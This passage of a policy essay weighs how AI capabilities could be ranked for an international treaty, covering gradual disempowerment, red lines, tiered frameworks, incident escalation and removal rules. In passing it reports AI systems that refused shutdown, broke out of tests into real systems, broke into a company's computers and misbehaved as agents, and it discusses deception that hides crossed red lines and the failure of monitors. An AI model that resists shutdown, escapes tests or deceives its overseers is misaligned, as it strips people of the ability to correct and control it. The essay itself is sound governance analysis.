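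At the end of this process, the loss would be as irreversible as one caused by a sudden takeover. Meta's and OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion would therefore cover it, but only once no remedy was left. Suppose that undoing society's dependence on AI takes 1 unit of effort in the first year, that the effort needed doubles every year, and that people are willing to make an effort of at most 100 units. A remedy still exists in the seventh year, when it takes 64 units, so the harm doesn't meet the criterion until the eighth year, when the remedy takes 128 units and it is too late to prevent the harm.

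In the part of its framework on emerging risks, Meta warns that people could gradually lose the skill and capacity to oversee AI until they could no longer intervene effectively. But it has not made this one of its graded outcomes, because its evaluation methods are not ready. This harm would be even harder to address under the American laws on catastrophic risk, which have a single-incident rule, because it would build up over decades and involve thousands of companies.

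One reply is that a gradual loss of control gives people time to respond. Voters can tax AI companies, require human officials for certain decisions or spread ownership more widely, and they can learn from the countries that go first. AI systems that follow instructions could also warn people about the trend and help them reverse it. These are advantages over a sudden disaster, but they help less if each country or company fears falling behind by acting alone, because everyone could then see the problem and still make it worse.

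The severity of the harm is also debatable. People who had lost political influence might live long and comfortable lives, so a scale based on deaths would record no harm. Many people already depend on power grids and financial markets that they cannot personally switch off or direct. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people can still reform those institutions collectively, and that comfort would depend on the continued goodwill of AI systems that did not need them. Whether such a loss of influence counts as a catastrophe depends partly on values, so evaluating a model cannot settle it.

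The most practical objection to ranking gradual disempowerment is that no particular capability causes it. The same model could strengthen people's influence in one country and weaken it in another, depending on who owns it and which decisions people hand over. A threshold for the share of officials, judges or managers that AI has replaced might detect the danger better than any test of a model. But that threshold would apply to a society rather than a model, so developers could not use it before releasing a product.

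### The case against the category

Sceptics can argue that loss of control ranks first because of how it is defined. It counts as irreversible because anything people recover from is excluded, and its severity has no limit because nobody has specified what would happen. Someone could define a "loss of control" over synthetic biology or financial markets in the same way and rank it above every hazard for which there is evidence. The strangelet scenario specified a particle and a process, so physicists could look for cases where the process should already have destroyed something, but a catastrophe with no stated mechanism cannot be tested this way.

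The actual incidents can also be described in ordinary terms. Software broke into a company's computers, and engineers stopped it. The developer's cybersecurity tier already covers this ability, and the possible damage depends on what the software can reach. On this view, developers should restrict access, watch for intrusions and keep backups, and the phrase "loss of control" only moves the capability up the ranking.

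Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and think societies can limit its power even as its capability grows. They also expect companies to have commercial reasons to avoid AI they cannot control, since it would make too many costly errors. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument, because OpenAI delayed valuable work after its agents misbehaved, but the commercial incentive had not prevented the break-in.

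The sceptics have a strong case against ranking loss of control above other catastrophes on severity alone, but a weaker one against the thresholds that companies have adopted. Misuse tiers are based on what a human attacker could do with a model, so they can miss a danger that arises inside a developer's own tests with no attacker present. Meta can measure whether its monitors work without settling what would happen if they all failed, and it would have good reasons to want working monitors even if the worst case were a large financial loss.

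Sceptics also have to say what evidence would change their minds before it is too late to act. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, accepts that it is inherently hard to regulate risks that do not exist yet, but warns that by the time people understand them rigorously, the risk of catastrophe may already be too high. For most harms, regulators can tighten the rules after a first case. They could not do this after a true loss of control, so the evidence has to come from tests and near misses. For instance, a reasonable sceptic could accept that much stricter limits would be justified if developers detected an incident but could not stop it for several weeks, even if it hurt nobody.

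## Proposals for an international list of AI capabilities

Companies and legislatures can choose their own ways of sorting AI capabilities, but an international list needs a method that rival governments will accept. Scientists, campaigners and a Chinese standards committee have made proposals. Some cover only which capabilities belong on the list, while others also rank them, though few rank them by severity alone.

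### Red lines and intolerable risks

A red line is a limit that governments would forbid any developer or AI system to cross. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five in Beijing in 2024. According to the World Internet Conference, red-line initiatives cover unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help in producing weapons.

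The scientists in Beijing did not rank their five red lines, and the worst harms behind them differ widely. One covers weapons of mass destruction, while the line on cyberattacks starts at serious financial losses. The scientists included deception because a system that misleads its developers and regulators could hide that it had crossed another line. Deception may not hurt anyone by itself, but a ranking by worst-case harm would have to place it level with the worst danger it could conceal.

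An unranked list is enough if the same prohibition applies to every entry. It is less useful to an inspectorate that can check only two of the five entries this year, or to a government that would accept a ban on some capabilities but only licensing for others.

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no such agreement is known. The red lines are meant to prevent "universally unacceptable" risks, so a capability would be listed only if every state agreed that its risks were unacceptable. A single state could keep a capability off the list by declaring its risks acceptable, however many people the capability could kill.

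In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to define when a risk becomes intolerable. Their criteria include severity, irreversibility and a short timescale, and are similar to OpenAI's and Meta's. These criteria help to decide whether a risk belongs on a list but not where to rank it, because one risk can be more severe than another but easier to reverse. A cyberattack might kill 10,000 people in a day and then end, while people might lose political influence slowly and permanently without anyone dying. A treaty would need a further rule to rank these two harms.

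### Tiers ordered by harm or by the strictest axis

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) comes closer to a ranking by severity. The non-profit, which campaigns on AI risk, put systems with negligible potential for harm, such as chess programs, in the lowest tier, followed by those with potential for minor harm and then those with potential for major harm. A developer would have to register a second-tier system with its national authority, and authorities would audit the system wherever people could use it.

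The descriptions of these tiers don't quite match their labels. A second-tier system might give instructions for building a biological weapon, but the instructions would be too unreliable to be useful. A third-tier system substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. The weapon could be the same in both cases, so the boundary depends on how much the model helps. That affects the probability of an attack more than its size. The third tier also has a trigger of 10²⁶ training operations.

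One of Toh and Jain's four axes is a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level a system only responds to prompts, and at the highest it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed. The top two levels move a system towards the strictest tier even if its other abilities would not, because autonomy makes any single misuse or malfunction more serious.

Their rule that the strictest axis decides the tier makes some errors more common and others rarer. Suppose that assessors have a 10% chance of rating a system too high on each axis, and that these errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the four ratings is too high, and so raises the system's tier, is

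1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If a system belongs in the top tier on two axes, and assessors have an independent 10% chance of missing each, they will miss both only 1% of the time. Ranking each system by its highest tier on any axis will place some too high, but that is a reasonable trade when a missed danger could cause permanent harm. Each axis added in negotiations will also tend to move systems upwards, and a treaty with ten axes could put nearly everything in the top tier.

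### China's grading of AI risks

China's official method grades AI applications more than capabilities. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, develops it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 edition introduced principles for grading risks. The current text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), grades them by factors including where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, reports that there are five grades.

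The setting and scale of use are partial proxies for severity, since an error in a system that thousands of hospitals use can hurt more people than the same error in a game. They are less suitable for a capability that is dangerous even when only one person uses it, since a model with only 50 users could still help one of them make a pathogen.

TC260 is also preparing a national standard. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, dates the draft to 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, the draft grades an application by both the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact, then applies the strictest standard that fits. The levels run from "low" to "extraordinarily major". This resembles Toh and Jain's strictest-level rule, but it also takes probability into account.

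| Proposal | What it covers | How it orders entries | Role of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Behaviours and abilities of AI systems | No order | None stated |
| Global Call, 2025 | Risks that every state finds unacceptable | No order | Left to governments |
| Berkeley thresholds, 2025 | Intolerable risks | Severity, irreversibility and timescale help to define "intolerable" | Part of the judgement |
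| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | AI systems | Negligible, minor or major potential harm | Enters through the increase in risk |
| Toh and Jain, 2026 | Access to AI systems | Highest tier on any axis | No axis for it |
| TC260, framework, 2026 | Risks from AI | Setting, intelligence and scale of use, among others | Not among the named dimensions |
| TC260, draft standard, 2026 | AI applications | Strictest applicable level | Combined with severity |

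These proposals would be hard to merge because some cover what a model can do wherever it runs, such as designing a new pathogen, and others cover how it is used, such as diagnosing patients in a hospital. A treaty could list capabilities and let each state grade the uses ranked below them, so China could keep its own method for most products. The states would still need a common method for the few capabilities ranked highest.

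### Which incidents need an international response

A treaty would also need a way to decide which AI incidents other countries should hear about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight checks for this and applied them to ten documented incidents. Assessors go through the checks in order:

1. whether AI helped to cause the incident
2. whether existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military
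3. whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole its weights, or its developer lost control of it
4. whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together
5. what kind of harm it did, and whether the harm was severe or catastrophic (the top two of five levels)
6. whether containing it requires several countries to work together
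7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere

Anything that meets the third check goes straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Gomez and colleagues modelled this on the World Health Organization's rule that states must report any case of smallpox. Other incidents escalate if the harm is at least severe and crosses borders. Weaker signals lead to an alert, and the assessors discard the rest.

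The seventh check covers irreversible harm. Assessors consider whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. This is more detailed than any of the company criteria, and the detail is useful because engineers might repair a system within days while the public stays misled for years. The rule for escalation does not mention this check, but Gomez and colleagues call irreversibility an independent dimension and give it as one reason for escalating two Russian influence campaigns. This leaves it unclear whether permanent harm could escalate an incident that was not already severe.

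Five of the ten incidents escalated. These were the two influence campaigns, a state-sponsored hacking operation that used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexual deepfakes that thousands of people made with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm among chatbot users. Two others led to alerts. In one, researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. The assessors discarded the other three, which were an alleged ricin plot in India, the military use of AI to choose targets, and a company's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting.

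The ricin case shows how much the order of the checks matters. Help with a chemical or biological weapon would have triggered immediate escalation at the third check, but the incident failed the first because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A worst-case ranking would have put it near the top. Discarding the incident is defensible, since the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology and AI may have played no part. However, an alert would have been an easy way to find out, because other governments might have had evidence about the same model.

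Escalating the deepfake and psychological cases required judgement. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image was a severe harm, but Gomez and colleagues escalated the incident by considering all the images together. They report that neither case reached the severe level in any one category of harm. Both scored one level lower in several categories, and the framework has no method for combining scores across categories. Applied strictly, the rule might have left both cases below the threshold for escalation.

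The exercise is good at finding gaps of this kind but gives little evidence of how reliable the checks are. The framework's designers also chose the incidents and judged the results, without an agreed set of right answers. They started with 27 possible criteria and dropped some that company frameworks rely on. For example, they decided that novelty alone did not justify escalation, whereas OpenAI uses it to separate its High and Critical tiers.

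### Ranking risks with MIT's severity levels

An international list might be easier to draw up if experts estimated the chance of each level of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts for such estimates for 24 AI risks, using the five-level scale from the study of 272 experts. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points between the levels to show how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations continue as they are, and once assuming that they take cost-effective precautions.

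The order depends on how one uses the points, as the three invented risks below show. The average rating treats the levels as the numbers 1 to 5. Case A assumes 10,000 deaths for a severe harm and 100 million for a catastrophic one, and case B assumes 800,000 and 2 million. All four numbers fit MIT's definitions, which put the boundary between severe and catastrophic at a million deaths.

| Risk | Points, from negligible to catastrophic | Average rating | Expected deaths, case A | Expected deaths, case B |
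|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70, 10, 5, 5, 10 | 1.75 | 10 million | 240,000 |
| Y | 10, 20, 35, 30, 5 | 3.00 | 5 million | 340,000 |
| Z | 20, 30, 45, 4, 1 | 2.36 | 1 million | 52,000 |

By the probability of catastrophe, the order is X, Y, Z. Expected deaths give the same order in case A, because the catastrophic level contributes nearly all of the total. In case B, X and Y change places. If *S* is the number of deaths in a severe harm and *C* the number in a catastrophic one, Y overtakes X when

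0.30*S* + 0.05*C* > 0.05*S* + 0.10*C*

which simplifies to *C* < 5*S*. When a catastrophe is many times deadlier than a severe harm, as in case A, the two methods largely agree. Most of the disagreement between severity-first ranking and expected harm then concerns probabilities too small or uncertain for a survey to capture. The average rating gives a third order, Y, Z, X, but it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor, so it is a poor guide to expected harm.

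The catastrophic level is also too broad to order the risks within it. It starts at a million deaths and includes human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people. It also covers a total surveillance state, which might kill few people. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so two risks with the same probability of catastrophe could involve completely different harms. The financial thresholds leave a gap between the severe level, which ends at $10 billion, and the catastrophic level, which starts at $100 billion.

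MIT's chart shows averages, which hide disagreement. An average of 10% for catastrophe could mean that every expert said 10%, or that one in ten said 100% and the rest said 0%. Negotiators would need to know which, because if experts were that divided, each government would probably choose the ones who agreed with it.

### Agreement on outcomes without agreement on odds

The best argument for a treaty that lists AI capabilities by severity first is that states can agree on which harms none of them would accept, even if they disagree about how likely those harms are. The framework from China's TC260 aims to keep AI under human control at all times and proposes work on shared principles for catastrophic risks. It also describes models that refused to shut down and broke out of tests into real systems. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing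 concern in the framework's previous edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. American companies have thresholds for similar dangers, even though their government and China's may never agree on how likely these are.

States can agree that an outcome is unacceptable and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Suppose two states agree that a capability could cause 10 million deaths and that banning it would cost $50 billion in lost benefits. One puts the chance of the disaster at 1 in 10, or 1 million expected deaths, so the ban would cost $50,000 per expected death prevented. The other puts it at 1 in 100,000, or 100 expected deaths, so the ban would cost $500 million per expected death prevented. The second state could refuse the ban even if it sincerely considers the outcome unacceptable.

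Severity-first listing therefore works better when the duties it imposes are cheap. If the entry required only testing and incident reports, at a cost of $50 million, the sceptical state would pay $500,000 for each expected death prevented, assuming these measures worked as well as a ban. States could begin with duties that even the most sceptical of them would accept and reserve bans for cases where their estimates are closer.

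### Value, exaggeration and denial

The top tier of such a list would contain capabilities that are in strong demand, unlike Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI model that can find unknown software flaws is valuable to every company that wants to fix its own, and one with biological skill could help make vaccines. If the top tier were banned, states would have a strong incentive to argue that their useful capabilities did not belong there.

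A treaty could avoid some of this by ranking capabilities by severity without automatically banning the most severe ones. Toh and Jain would let vetted organisations use systems in their strictest tier, with identity checks, records and a way to withdraw access. They would forbid only systems above a separate safety limit. A vetted hospital could then use a dangerous biological model that the public could not download. But whoever approves the organisations would decide who benefits, and poorer countries may suspect that most of those approved will be American or Chinese.

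States could also exaggerate worst cases for their own purposes. TC260 counts foreign export controls on chips, software and services as an inherent safety risk of AI. A sudden loss of chips could disrupt a hospital that depended on AI. Yet the American government regards those controls as a way to reduce danger, and each side could describe a chain of events in which the other's policy ends in disaster. A plausibility requirement would not reject either story outright. A rule that entries must describe something an AI system can do would exclude export controls, which are government actions.

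Denial is likely where a state has most to hide. The World Internet Conference leaves military AI out of its analysis, and Gomez and colleagues defer to laws that exclude it. A treaty with the same exemption could restrict the ability to attack power grids in civilian models but not in military ones, although the harm would be equally severe. Including military systems would make the list more consistent, but fewer states would sign the treaty and fewer still would allow inspections.

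### Getting entries off the list

Removing an entry could be harder than adding one. A party can propose an entry by describing a plausible scenario, but removing it seems to require proof that the scenario cannot happen. If the parties add four entries a year and each existing entry has a 20% chance of removal each year, the list will settle at about 20 entries, where additions and removals balance (4 ÷ 0.2). If the yearly chance of removal is only 2%, the list will grow towards 200. Inspectors would then spend much of their time on dangers that nobody still believed in, as laboratories did under the early rules on recombinant DNA.

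Capabilities would be easier to remove from the list if each entry set out the steps from the capability to the harm, the evidence for each step and the result that would refute it. Since every step must be credible for a capability to be listed, a critic could challenge the listing by refuting one necessary step. If there were several paths to the harm, the critic would have to refute a necessary step in each. For example, if an entry assumed that a model could guide novices through growing a virus, several large trials in which novices failed despite the model's help would be a reason to reconsider the entry. Those trials would no longer count as evidence once better models appeared.

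This remedy is weakest for loss of control, because even the people most worried about it decline to predict the later steps. A treaty could follow Meta's example and list failures of particular controls, such as losing the ability to monitor a model. It would also have to keep some causal paths secret, because a precise account of how to cause an epidemic could help someone do it. States without access to that account would have to trust the states that had read it.

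Independent review could provide some of that trust. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes decide on tiers, while an international standards body would publish the criteria and the evidence each tier requires. The reviewers would need to include people who build AI and also specialists in whatever normally limits the harm, whom Asilomar lacked. They would also need information from developers. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most early signs of trouble but have the least incentive to report them, which is a good argument for mandatory reporting.

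Few countries could contribute equally to such a review. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A panel staffed by the countries with the most experience might be competent but would look like a club of AI powers. One solution would be to let any party choose some of the reviewers and require all reviewers to publish their reasons for each step, leaving out dangerous details.

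Expiry dates would shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep an entry. If an entry lapsed after three years unless the parties renewed it, nobody would have to prove that a danger was impossible. But renewal would then depend heavily on the voting rule. If it required ten states to agree and each had an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A state close to acquiring a dangerous capability could also block renewal by voting against it when the entry was due to expire.

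Renewal by a large majority would reduce this problem. An entry could also drop one tier when it expired, instead of disappearing. A short period makes sense for entries on harms that people could stop or repair, because the parties could restore an entry after a mistake. Entries on harms that nobody could undo should last longer and lapse only after a completed review, since a missed meeting does not show that the capability is safe.

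Separate criteria for removal would help the parties to an AI treaty decide whether a capability should stay on the list. The treaty could allow removal if a step needed to cause the harm is found not to work, or if a new defence makes the harm easy to stop. When the harm is irreversible, it could also require stronger evidence for removal than for listing. That would prevent a capability from moving on and off the list with every new study, though it would keep some mistaken entries on the list longer.

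A period without incidents should count toward removing a capability from the list only if incidents were likely. If a capability has an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten years without one are 99% likely, so they are almost no evidence that the estimate was too high. They would be good evidence if the estimate were 1 in 5, because ten such years would then be only about 11% likely. The most severe entries will often have low probabilities, so states will rarely be able to remove them just by waiting.

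A capability should stay on the list even if it becomes widely available. If a developer published the weights of a model with a listed capability, restrictions on other models would achieve less, and their developers would ask for them to be relaxed. But if wide availability were a ground for removal, a state could get an entry removed by publishing a model, even though the harm would be no less severe. The entry's duties should instead shift from preventing access to preparing defences, for example by stocking vaccines or repairing software.
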